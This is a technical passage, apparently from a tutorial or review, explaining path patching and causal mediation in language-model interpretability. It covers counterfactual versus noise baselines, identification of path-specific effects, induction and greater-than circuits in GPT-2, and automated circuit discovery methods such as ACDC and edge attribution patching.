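An experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows that the choice between noise and a real alternative can matter a great deal. They prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that N-", with N between 0 and 100. The model tends to continue with a number somewhat larger than N, especially a round number, as in "20-30". The researchers wanted to know which attention heads use N to influence the prediction.

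They tested each of the 144 heads by treating all the paths through it as unimportant. Those paths received either a prompt with a different number or the original prompt with random noise added. The noise made additional heads appear important, including 5.6 and 6.1 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). The table gives the probability that the model's next token is a number, and the KL divergence between the changed and the ordinary predictions.

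| Heads changed | Number comes next, with noise | Number comes next, with another N | KL divergence with noise | KL divergence with another N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| All 144 | 26.9% | 88.1% | 2.328 | 3.108 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that these two heads help the model detect that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise can destroy that information, but substituting a different number preserves it. The last row supports this reading of the two methods. Substituting another number in all the heads changes the predictions more than noise does, but it only changes which number the model predicts and leaves the probability that some number comes next unchanged.

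The evidence about the two heads is weaker. Noise may have disrupted them just by producing vectors unlike any the model had processed, which would also have disrupted later heads that use their output. A prompt with an ordinary word in place of N would have tested the suggestion more directly, because it removes the number but keeps the text normal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the suggestion speculation, and add that one can't say which method represents the true mechanism better without knowing what that mechanism is.

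Substituting a number was still the right choice for the question they asked. Every prompt in the comparison contains a number, so a head that only detects numbers gives the same output on all of them and shows no effect. Studying how the model comes to produce a number at all would require a comparison prompt for which it produces something else.

### How far results move with the comparison

Vaidvanathan and colleagues (2026) ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of noising each one on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Head 5.5 came second when the counterfactual prompt contained three unrelated names, but when the prompt only swapped the names it fell out of the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit for this task. This head is one of several that help detect a repeated name. Unrelated names remove the repetition, so patching from them deprives the model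 of what the head contributes, whereas swapped names leave a repetition in place.

The counterfactual also affects how well noising and denoising agree. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the two methods' rankings of heads using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around zero for unrelated ones. For GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.92 with swapped names and 0.51 with unrelated names. It was above 0.99 on a grammar task in which the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, but only 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium with unrelated names. The choice of reference may therefore hardly matter for two nearly identical prompts, but for more distant ones it can change which heads a study reports. Close prompts can also have a drawback, since the swapped names that made the rankings agree also hid head 5.5.

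Méloux and colleagues varied the amount of noise instead of the wording, adding noise of nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5, to the embeddings of GPT-2 small and extracting circuits at each. Different strengths produced different circuits, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. Even without noise, the exactly measured effects of individual edges varied across pairs of prompts, with a standard deviation that was often about half the mean.

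Méloux and colleagues also compared counterfactual inputs with averages in a Llama model with one billion parameters. On the task of predicting a later year, averages gave a circuit of 28 edges and counterfactual inputs gave one of 16. The reported overlap of 0.571 equals 16/28, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. On the grammar task, the two circuits shared 24 of 25 edges. They emphasise a much lower overlap of 0.086 on the first task, but that comparison also changed how they combined scores across prompts, so replacing averages with counterfactual inputs accounts for only part of the drop.

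Mueller and colleagues made a wider comparison in their benchmark, scoring circuits by how closely their behaviour matched the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes. When they estimated each edge's effect with a fast gradient-based method, counterfactual inputs led to better circuits than averages in all eleven combinations of task and model they tested. For GPT-2 small on the sentences about two names, the average mismatch was 0.03 with counterfactual inputs, 0.29 with averages, and 0.30 with a constant trained to do as little harm as possible.

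This advantage arises partly because Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit using counterfactual inputs, as they recognise. They also trained one model to contain a known circuit, to check directly whether a method found the right edges. On that model, the same gradient method did slightly better with averages, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One artificial model is limited evidence, but the result suggests that the large gaps elsewhere come at least as much from using the same kind of input in the search and the test as from finding the true mechanism.

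Circuits with different edges can still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for their copying task from common tokens and from rare ones. The circuits had visibly different edges, but those extracted from one group of tokens generally worked on the others. In every model but the smallest, a core of edges shared by most groups was enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. When a new counterfactual changes a circuit, a researcher can run each circuit on the other's inputs before concluding that the mechanism is different.

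For a first search, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend comparing prompts that differ in one respect, which shows what each component responds to. Such prompts leave less to repair, which makes denoising more sensitive, but they also leave less to break, which makes noising less sensitive. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend noising all the components outside it, using counterfactual prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. For example, if the prompts vary only the names, a circuit that ignores the position of the names can pass the test.

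## Identification: why the effect can be computed in a network but often not in a population

Choosing a reference value specifies which path-specific effect an investigator wants, but she may still be unable to calculate it. An epidemiologist, for example, doesn't know the function f_Y. She has patient records and trial results, which many different sets of functions could have produced. Her data identify a quantity if every set of functions that fits both the data and her causal graph gives the same value for it. If two sets give different values, more data of the same kind won't show which is right. This problem differs from having too small a sample, which more patients would fix.

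Avin and colleagues assume that the investigator knows the graph and the exact distribution of results from every possible experiment on its variables, including experiments that set several variables at once. They prove that even this information is not enough to determine some path-specific effects.

### One patient, two treatments

The natural direct effect of Pearl's headache-causing drug requires Y(x, Z_x*), a patient's recovery on the drug with the amount of aspirin he would take without it. To observe this, a doctor would first have to see how much aspirin the patient takes without the drug, then give him the drug and hold him to that amount. Pearl, crediting Robins and Greenland, points out that this means testing the same people twice. Randomising patients into two groups doesn't help, because the doctor can't see how much aspirin the treated patients would have taken without the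 drug. Occasionally a patient can go through both treatments, but not if the first cures him or changes how he responds to the second.

Average effects can still be computed if the model is Markovian, meaning that each background factor enters only one function, so no hidden factor affects both aspirin and recovery. The amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug is then independent of how he would respond to the drug at a given aspirin dose. The investigator can therefore average the recovery rates of treated patients at each aspirin dose, weighting each rate by how common that dose is among untreated patients. The natural direct effect of 0.32 in the homework example came from a calculation of this kind.

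This assumption connects two situations that never occur together, and Robins and colleagues show that it can fail even when no experiment on the three variables would reveal the failure. They imagine a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness that sometimes provokes a harmful immune reaction in the eye. In the trial, ivermectin is assigned at random and a clinic treats the reaction. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take ivermectin, and there is no clinic. Some people accept medicine more readily than others. This trait affects who accepts the clinic's treatment in the trial and who takes ivermectin outside it, but it never affects both in the same setting.

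The trait therefore does not distort the relation between ivermectin and eyesight in either setting. But the natural direct effect of being in the trial combines the ivermectin choices people make outside it with the clinic they would have inside it, and the trait affects both. The usual formula then generally gives a wrong answer, and experiments that set trial membership and ivermectin would not reveal the error.

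An investigator who assumes only what such experiments could check can only narrow the effect to a range. The bounds from Robins and colleagues put the natural direct effect of the school programme between −0.04 and 0.56.

### The recanting witness

Pearl's 2001 paper left open the question of which path-specific effects an investigator can identify. Avin and colleagues answer it with a condition on the graph. Let g be the edge subgraph that selects the paths from X to Y. A variable R, other than X itself, is a recanting witness if the graph contains all of these:

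- a path from X to R inside g
- a path from R to Y inside g
- another path from R to Y that uses an edge outside g

A variable R is a recanting witness if it has to behave as if the cause were x on one outgoing route and as if it were x* on another. No collection of experiments can identify the effect if the graph contains such a variable. Without one, experiments do identify the effect in a Markovian model, but they may not when hidden factors affect several variables at once.

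Avin and colleagues illustrate the condition with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. In their graph, AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through painkillers.

Suppose we ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. This excludes the edge from painkillers to survival. Headaches have no other route to survival, so we can exclude the edge from AZT to headaches instead, and the effect stays the same. Writing a for AZT and a* for no AZT, the chance of survival in the modified model is

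Σ_h P(S_(a,h) = 1) × P(H_a* = h).

One experiment gives the frequency of headaches without AZT, and another gives survival on AZT at each level of headache. The investigator can multiply these results because they concern different variables with independent background factors.

We can also ask how AZT affects survival when we exclude its effect through antibiotics. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. We keep the direct route and exclude the edge from antibiotics to survival. The direct route then uses the pneumonia a patient would have with AZT, while the antibiotics must match the pneumonia he would have without it. The investigator therefore needs to know how many patients would get pneumonia with AZT but not without it. Trials can measure how common pneumonia is in each case, but not how many patients would get it in both.

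The proof implies that an investigator can rewrite any identifiable effect to exclude only edges leaving the cause. Every variable after the cause then has a single value, and overlap does not arise.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues prove that the overlap matters by building two models. In both, R depends on a cause X, which is 0 or 1, and on a background factor U_R, which is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The models differ only in the function for R.

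| U_R | Model 1: R if X = 0 | Model 1: R if X = 1 | Model 2: R if X = 0 | Model 2: R if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, setting X to 0 gives R = 1 in two thirds of people, and setting X to 1 gives R = 1 in one third. An experiment that sets R itself overrides the only function that differs between the models. No experiment can therefore distinguish them, but they differ in how individuals respond to X. In model 1, a third of people have R = 0 under X = 0 and R = 1 under X = 1, while nobody does in model 2.

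To turn this into a path-specific effect, Avin and colleagues add two variables: V, which copies R, and Y, which is 1 if at least one of V, R and a fair coin U_Y is 1. We select the path X → R → V → Y, exclude the edge R → Y, and move X from 0 to 1. Y then receives V as it would be under X = 1 and R as it would be under X = 0, which makes R a recanting witness.

| U_R | Model 1: V and R as Y receives them | Chance that Y = 1 | Model 2: V and R as Y receives them | Chance that Y = 1 |
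|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1 | | 5/6 |

At the reference value, X = 0, the chance that Y = 1 is 5/6 in both models. The path-specific effect is therefore 1/6 in model 1 and zero in model 2. An investigator who knew the exact result of every experiment still couldn't tell whether this path has any average effect.

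Avin and colleagues mention that linear models are an exception. If every function is linear, the effect along a path is the change in X multiplied by the coefficients on the path's edges, and experiments can measure each coefficient. The overlap doesn't matter, because the average of a sum depends only on the averages of its terms.

Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024) write in *Recanting twins* that recanting witnesses are common in applied research. They propose replacing the witness with a "twin", a random draw from its distribution. If Y received a random draw of R from the X = 0 distribution instead of the person's own value, the chance that Y = 1 would be 8/9 in both models. The answer is now unique, but it answers a different question, because Y combines values from two people.

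### Why a network escapes

In a network, the researcher can compute individual responses directly. She runs the network on x_r and then on x_c to get both values of every node. She can then use the weights to calculate what each later node would output given any mixture of these values. Identification is trivial because there are no other candidate functions to rule out.

The two-layer network contains a recanting witness. When we select the path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y, node A has a route to Y through f1 that belongs to g and a direct route that doesn't. In the run that gave an output of 28, f1 received A = 5 while Y received A = 3. We can calculate that output with a few additions and a squaring because we know the network's functions. If A were a patient's pneumonia and the functions were unknown, the calculation would be impossible in general.

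A transformer has such nodes throughout. Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe that its skip connections guarantee a recanting witness for every component that a researcher might patch. The witness is the residual stream just before the component, which feeds the component but also bypasses it. (The rule needs a node between the cause and the component. In the two-layer network, patching f0 excludes only an edge that leaves x itself, so there is no witness.)

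Vaidvanathan and colleagues take this as a reason to suspect that activation patching doesn't isolate a component's own contribution. The inference is doubtful, because the criterion concerns what can be learned from experiments when the functions are unknown, and a network's functions are known. They then measure interaction, which is a separate problem. The aspirin patient's recovery comes entirely from interaction, although his graph has no recanting witness, and a linear model can have a recanting witness without any interaction.

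A study that reports an average over prompts still has to estimate it from a sample, which leaves some statistical uncertainty. Sampling more prompts reduces this uncertainty, but collecting data on more patients would never distinguish model 1 from model 2.

### Splitting the cause or copying the graph

Robins and colleagues want every effect to correspond to something an experimenter could do, at least in principle, so they split smoking into nicotine (N) and everything else in a cigarette (O). Existing data cover only people exposed to both or neither, so they ask what a future trial would find for N alone and O alone.

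If there are no hidden common causes, the investigator can answer that question from existing data exactly when no variable has both N and O as parents. Suppose smoking also affects body weight, which affects blood pressure and the heart. (Robins and colleagues leave this variable unnamed.) If only nicotine or only the other ingredients change weight, she can predict the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes from data on ordinary ones, though the two cases need different formulas. If both change weight, she has to wait for the trial. The trial is still useful in the first two cases because it can prove her prediction wrong.

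In the original graph, body weight is a recanting witness for the natural direct effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure. This effect requires the heart to respond to a person's weight as a smoker, and blood pressure to respond to the same person's weight as a non-smoker. No combination of N and O produces this, because each person in the trial has only one weight. Splitting the treatment therefore doesn't recover the effect, but replaces it with questions that an experiment can answer, which may be better questions for a manufacturer or a health ministry.

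The finest split gives the treatment a separate part for each arrow that leaves it. In the two-layer network, two arrows leave x, one to f0 and one to A, so x splits into two parts. Each part can take the input 1 or 2, which gives four combinations.

| Value sent to f0 | Value sent directly to A | A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

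Treeify also copies A, which allows 16 combinations. The output of 28 isn't in this table because it needs A to be both 5 and 3 in the same calculation. If the functions were unknown, experiments could in general identify only the four outcomes in the table. The other 12 send different values down two paths that begin with the same arrow, which Robins and colleagues show is the sign of a recanting witness.

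A researcher can store two versions of A in software, whereas nobody can give a patient a second body weight. The tree therefore satisfies the demand for a feasible intervention in one respect, because she can set each copy of A and run the result. But the network she runs is larger than the original, which computes one A for each input and sends the same value everywhere.

### States that no input produces

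In the run that gives 28, the output node adds f1 = 25 to A = 3. No input produces this pair, because in any ordinary run f1 is the square of A, so 25 occurs only with 5 or −5. The mismatch does no harm here because the node only adds its two inputs. In a transformer, later layers apply nonlinear functions to such mixtures and may respond in ways they never do to real text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that a counterfactual input close to the original keeps activations nearer their normal range, but this only reduces the problem.

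Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how patching takes a network outside its normal states in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their first example, a layer's activations always lie in a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both in the disc, but patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside it, about 1.41r from the origin. They prove that some patch of this kind will leave the normal region unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

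They then tested three methods that alter activations within a layer, and each produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. None of the three was path patching, so the experiments don't show how far path patching typically moves activations from their natural values.

A patch that moves activations outside their normal region can mislead a researcher even when the output looks right. Grant and colleagues give a small example in which three units each take a vector of four numbers as input. A unit outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive, and the score is the sum of the three outputs. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. The patch adds to each B vector the average A vector minus the average B vector, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

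| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B vector, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B vector, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched vectors are now classified as A, but the first is classified that way only because the patch activates unit 3, which is inactive for every natural vector. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this result that she has found how the network represents the class, when the patch worked through a mechanism that the network never uses for natural vectors.

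The damage can also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a class C, whose score depends on unit 3 and on a number supplied by the context. While that number is below 0.75, the first patched vector still gives A. When the number is between 0.75 and 1, the patched vector gives C, although no natural vector would. A researcher who tested only contexts with numbers below 0.75 would miss this, and testing every context is impossible in practice.

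There is still a good case for accepting some unnatural states. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v with Wv = 0, the layer's output does not change. Or suppose that two features normally rise and fall together, and that later layers use only the sign of one of them. Replacing that feature's value with a smaller one of the same sign creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues conclude that whether an unnatural state does harm depends on the claim being made. Adding v is harmless to a claim about what the layer computes as a whole, but it can undermine a claim about the individual multiplications inside it.

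Path-specific effects in particular give a more basic reason to allow unnatural combinations. In ordinary runs, all the routes from an input carry the same input, so their contributions change together. A researcher who refused every unnatural combination could never change one route while keeping the others fixed. Pearl's definition requires such a combination for the aspirin patient too. His natural direct effect depends on what would happen if he took the drug without aspirin, though in fact he always takes the two together.

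Grant and colleagues also tried to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. Their method adds a penalty while a program learns which directions in a layer to patch. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less successful at producing the predicted behaviour. They caution that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden mechanisms like unit 3. Path patching has no learning stage where a researcher could add the penalty, but she can follow two of their other suggestions by looking for units that become active only in patched runs and repeating the experiment in other contexts to see whether the result holds.

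## Testing and finding the paths that explain a behaviour

A researcher who has a network's weights can compute any path-specific effect in it, but a real network has far too many paths to try them all. She can guess which paths matter and test the guess, or have a program search for them. Either way, she needs a score for how well a set of paths explains the network's behaviour.

### Scoring a hypothesis

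Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a hypothesis by four things: a graph of the network, a measure δ of how far apart two outputs are, a set of important paths, and a distribution of input pairs (x_r, x_c). They run path patching on many pairs and average the error, which they call the average unexplained effect:

AUE(H) = E[δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))].

A perfectly correct hypothesis would give zero error on every pair. They found this requirement too strict for modern networks, because a researcher would have to narrow the inputs severely or count nearly every path as important. The average error can be low despite large errors on a few inputs, so they suggest using the largest error instead where rare failures matter.

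If the output is a single number and δ is the absolute difference, then

AUE(H) = E|G_H(x_r, x_c) − G(x_r)|.

The quantity between the bars is the path-specific effect through the unimportant paths, so the average unexplained effect is the average size of that effect.

To give the error a scale, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide it by the error of the hypothesis that no path matters. Every path then receives x_c, and the output is simply G(x_c). They call this denominator the average total effect (ATE), though Pearl's total effect keeps its sign and theirs need not. The score is

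proportion explained = 1 − AUE(H)/ATE.

We return to the two-layer network, with x_r = 1, and consider the hypothesis that only the path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y is unimportant.

| Counterfactual input | Total effect | Effect through the "unimportant" path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 16 |
| 0 | −12 | −8 |
| −1 | −6 | −8 |
| Average | 4 | 0 |
| Average size | 16 | 10.7 |

The proportion explained is 1 − 10.7/16, or 33 per cent. On the third pair alone it would be 1 − 8/6, or −33 per cent, because changing one path moves the output further than changing all of them. Since the score can be negative, it is not a true proportion.

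If the researcher averages the outputs before taking the difference, the effects through this path cancel, and the same hypothesis explains 100 per cent of the average total effect of 4, even though it is wrong about all three pairs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues used a difference between averages to score their circuit for the sentences with two names, so errors on individual sentences could have cancelled.

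In experiments on language models, the last node of the graph is often the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Paths that only shift probability among the wrong tokens then count as unimportant, which usually allows a smaller hypothesis. However, a confident and accurate model has a very large loss when it receives the wrong input. This makes the denominator of the score so large that even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100 per cent.

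### Induction in a two-layer model

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first used these scores to study induction, in which a model predicts that a repeated sequence will continue as it did before. For example, GPT-2 assigns "athan" a far higher probability after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" than after "N" alone.

The standard account involves two attention heads. Let position i be that of the second "N", and position j that of the first "athan". In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so position j records that "N" came just before it. In the second layer, an induction head's query at i matches this information in the key at j. The head therefore gives j a large attention weight and copies "athan" from there, which raises that token's logit.

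The researchers tested the account on a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Attention patterns suggested that head 0.0 was a previous-token head and that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. The researchers used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 passages that the model had not seen in training, taken from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

To measure the total effect of heads 1.5 and 1.6, they sent a different, randomly chosen passage down every path through these heads and kept the original passage on all other paths. The loss at each token changed by 0.702 on average, roughly equivalent to doubling or halving the probability of the actual next token. This figure is the denominator for all the proportions in the table below. An explanation that scored 100 per cent would account for the two heads' entire effect on the loss, but not for the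 rest of the model.

The initial hypothesis is the standard account of induction heads, expressed in terms of paths. Under this hypothesis, an induction head's values come only from the token at j and its queries only from the token at i, both through the skip connection around the first layer. Its keys come only from the previous-token head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested each claim separately and then all of them together.

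| Version of the hypothesis | Values only | Queries only | Keys only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | about 53% | 28.2% |
| Same tokens through any first-layer head | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Three-token window for queries and keys | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Keys of head 1.5 may also depend on the token at j | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The researchers first changed the hypothesis after noticing that several first-layer heads attend largely to their own position. Such a head outputs a transformed copy of the current token, and an induction head could have learned to read both that copy and the original. They therefore added eight paths each for queries and values, one per first-layer head. To compute a query under this hypothesis, they combined the last token of the original passage with the earlier tokens of the other passage. For keys, they allowed the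 token at j − 1 to travel through any first-layer head but excluded all earlier tokens. The key score hardly changed, which suggested that the earlier tokens mattered.

So the next version let queries and keys depend on three tokens each. In a text that repeats "New York City", matching both "New" and "York" is stronger evidence that "City" comes next than matching "York" alone. The attention patterns made this plausible, since some first-layer heads, particularly 0.6, attend to several recent tokens. A window of three was the shortest that performed well. But the gain was only 6.6 points, and almost half the effect remained unexplained.

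To find what was missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens. They fixed one passage, sent many counterfactual passages through head 1.5, and averaged the change in loss at each token, this time keeping the sign. In a newspaper article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model did worse on repeated occurrences of "Bat" and "Newport". It did better on "Jazz" where the article said "Newport Jazz" after an earlier "Newport Folk". The intact model had predicted "Folk" there by induction.

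They proposed that head 1.5 also raises the probability of tokens that have already occurred, whatever came before them, a simpler behaviour they call parroting. To test this, they compared tokens for which induction is especially useful with uncommon tokens that had appeared earlier in the passage. On the induction tokens, the average unexplained effect was 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907, so 76 per cent was explained. On the repeated tokens, it was 0.777 against a baseline of 1.444, so 46 per cent was explained.

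For the full dataset, the same comparison gives an unexplained effect of 0.244 and a baseline of 0.432, not 0.702. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues attribute these figures to the three-token hypothesis, but 55.2 per cent cannot be calculated from 0.244 and either baseline. The comparison appears in their analysis of head 1.5, so 0.432 is probably the effect of patching that head alone.

Parroting requires the head to give position j more weight because of which token is there, and the hypothesis had so far excluded this information from the keys. Including it for head 1.5 raised the score by 18.3 points to 73.5 per cent, which is good evidence that the added paths matter. It doesn't establish that they carry out parroting, because path patching locates an effect without identifying the computation. To identify the computation, the researchers rely on attention patterns, in which head 1.5 repeatedly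 attended to names such as "Brazil" whatever the context. These results come from one very small model, but even there the standard account captured little more than a quarter of what its two induction heads do.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues built a hypothesis from scratch about how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They scored the model by the total probability it gave to end years after the start year, minus the total it gave to all other years. On 10,000 prompts, it scored 81.7 per cent.

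The researchers worked backwards from the logits, patching the direct path from one component at a time with that component's output on the 1701 prompt. MLPs 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1 had the largest effects. Because an MLP cannot move the start year from an earlier position in the sentence, they next patched the paths leading into these MLPs, which identified six more heads in layers 5 to 8. The heads attend to the start year and pass it on, and the later MLPs raise the logits of the years after it.

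Path patching also separated each MLP's direct contribution from its contribution through later MLPs. The table shows how much the model's score falls when each kind of path carries activations from the 1701 prompt.

| Component | Direct path to the logits | Paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | all of its effect | none possible |

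Activation patching would have shown that MLP 8 matters, but not that it acts mainly through the other MLPs. MLP 8's output fits this role, since it marks the start year itself and does not favour later years. The researchers then patched the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. Few had a noticeable effect and none computes greater-than alone, but the ten most important together roughly compute it.

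In a final test, they gave the original prompt only to the paths in the circuit and the 1701 prompt to everything else. The score was 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the original. When they swapped the inputs, the score fell to −36.6 per cent, which means the model now gave wrong years more probability than right ones. These are strong results for a small part of the network, but the 89 per cent is a ratio of two averages, so it can't be compared with the proportions from the induction study. The circuit also produced a larger jump in probability from the year before the start year to the year after it, 8 per cent compared with 6 per cent in the full model.

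The researchers tested whether the circuit computes greater-than more generally or only handles the lengths of wars. On prompts about a price range from $17YY to $17, the same circuit recovered 88.9 per cent of performance. On rising sequences of numbers it recovered 67.8 per cent, and 90.3 per cent after the researchers added MLP 7 and two heads. GPT-2 also uses the circuit when a war "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", and wrongly predicts a later year. The circuit could have solved "17YY is smaller than 17", but the model relies on other components there and repeats YY.

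### Removing edges one at a time

These studies required many rounds of patching and much judgment about what to try next. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a simple automatic method on their number-range prompts. It added heads in order of their separate effects, and eight of the 144 explained 98 per cent. Most search programs work with edges, which are far fewer than paths.

Patching one edge measures the effect through all the paths that use it, so we can't tell from an edge's score which path is responsible. In the two-layer network, the edge A → f1 is on two paths, which start at x3 and x2. Giving the edge the value it has on x_c = 2 changes the output from 12 to 39, an effect of 27. Patching each path alone gives effects of 16 and 7.

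The best-known search algorithm is Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), by Conmy and colleagues. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by overwriting each with its value on x_c, while keeping the edges it has already removed overwritten. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge.

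Here is the procedure applied to the two-layer network, with x_r = 1, x_c = 2 and τ = 8. The output is a single number, so the absolute error replaces the KL divergence.

| Edge tried | Output without it | Error | Rise in error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 → Y | 39 | 27 | 27 | Keep |
| A → Y | 15 | 3 | 3 | Remove |
| A → f1 | 42 | 30 | 27 | Keep |
| f0 → A | 31 | 19 | 16 | Keep |
| x → A | 22 | 10 | 7 | Remove |
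| x → f0 | 42 | 30 | 20 | Keep |

The remaining four edges form the single path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y. The final error of 10 exceeds the threshold because τ limits the error added at each step, not the total. With τ = 5, the edge x → A would have stayed, and the circuit would have had two paths and a total error of 3. There is no basis in the network for choosing one threshold over the other.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand. On two tiny transformers that ran a known program, ACDC performed poorly with counterfactual inputs, but it recovered the exact circuit at any threshold when Conmy and colleagues set edges to zero instead. ACDC also tends to miss components that lower the right answer's score, such as those Wang and colleagues had found in the circuit for the two-name sentences.

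### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC needs a separate run of the network for each edge it tries, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by estimating all the effects at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change there:

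estimated effect = (value on x_c − value on x_r) × gradient on x_r.

Two forward runs give the values, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every edge, using the same calculation as in training. The estimate can be far off for a large change, because the gradient is only correct near the starting point. For example, the value on the edge A → f1 changes from 3 to 6. The function f1 squares its input, so the gradient at 3 is 6 and the estimate is 6 × 3 = 18, while the true effect is 36 − 9 = 27.

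The gradient can even be zero where the effect is large. It is always zero if the output measure is the KL divergence from the unpatched model, because that divergence is at its minimum before patching. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over several inputs on the straight line between x_c and x_r. They call this method EAP-IG because it combines EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique that averages gradients in the same way to find which input words matter. They use five steps, so EAP-IG takes up to five times as much compute as EAP, but still very little.

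| Edge | True effect | EAP | EAP-IG, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → f1 | 27 | 18 | 25.2 |
| f0 → A | 18 | 14 | 18.8 |
| x → A | 8 | 7 | 9.4 |

EAP-IG is closer on the first two edges but overshoots on the third. The blended inputs change the whole network at once, so the averaged gradient includes some influence from the other paths, which patching an edge leaves on x_r.

In real models, EAP can find useful circuits even when its estimates are poor. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with previously published circuits. EAP recovered the published edges better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. But when they checked EAP's scores against exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects and were typically about double their size. A search only has to rank the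 important edges near the top, which is easier than measuring their effects accurately. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which beat EAP alone in their test.

Agreement with a published circuit is a weak standard, because people made those circuits by hand and may have missed edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov measured how much of the model's performance each circuit preserved, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits preserved none of the performance until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP ranked a crucial edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low. EAP-IG ranked that edge high and did well with far fewer edges. On the two-name sentences, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60 per cent, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 80 per cent.

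Accelerated Path Patching (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025, *APP*) also saves work, by shrinking the network before patching it. It borrows a pruning method for making models smaller, which scores each attention head from its weights and activations. That method tends to discard heads that matter only for a particular task, so Andersen and colleagues add a variant that scores heads using the difference between their activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. They then run ordinary path patching on every head that either version selects.

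Pruning removed 56 per cent of the heads on average, and the whole procedure needed 60 to 93 per cent less computation than path patching on the full model. Across four models and five tasks, the resulting circuits restored an average of 70.4 per cent of the original logit difference, compared with 76.0 per cent for plain path patching. They contained about 64 per cent of the heads that plain path patching found. The procedure cannot recover a head once it has been pruned, which may help explain some of the larger losses, such as the fall from 92.6 to 68.3 per cent for GPT-2 Large on the two-name sentences. The method also leaves out MLPs, so it would miss most of the greater-than circuit.

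### A common benchmark

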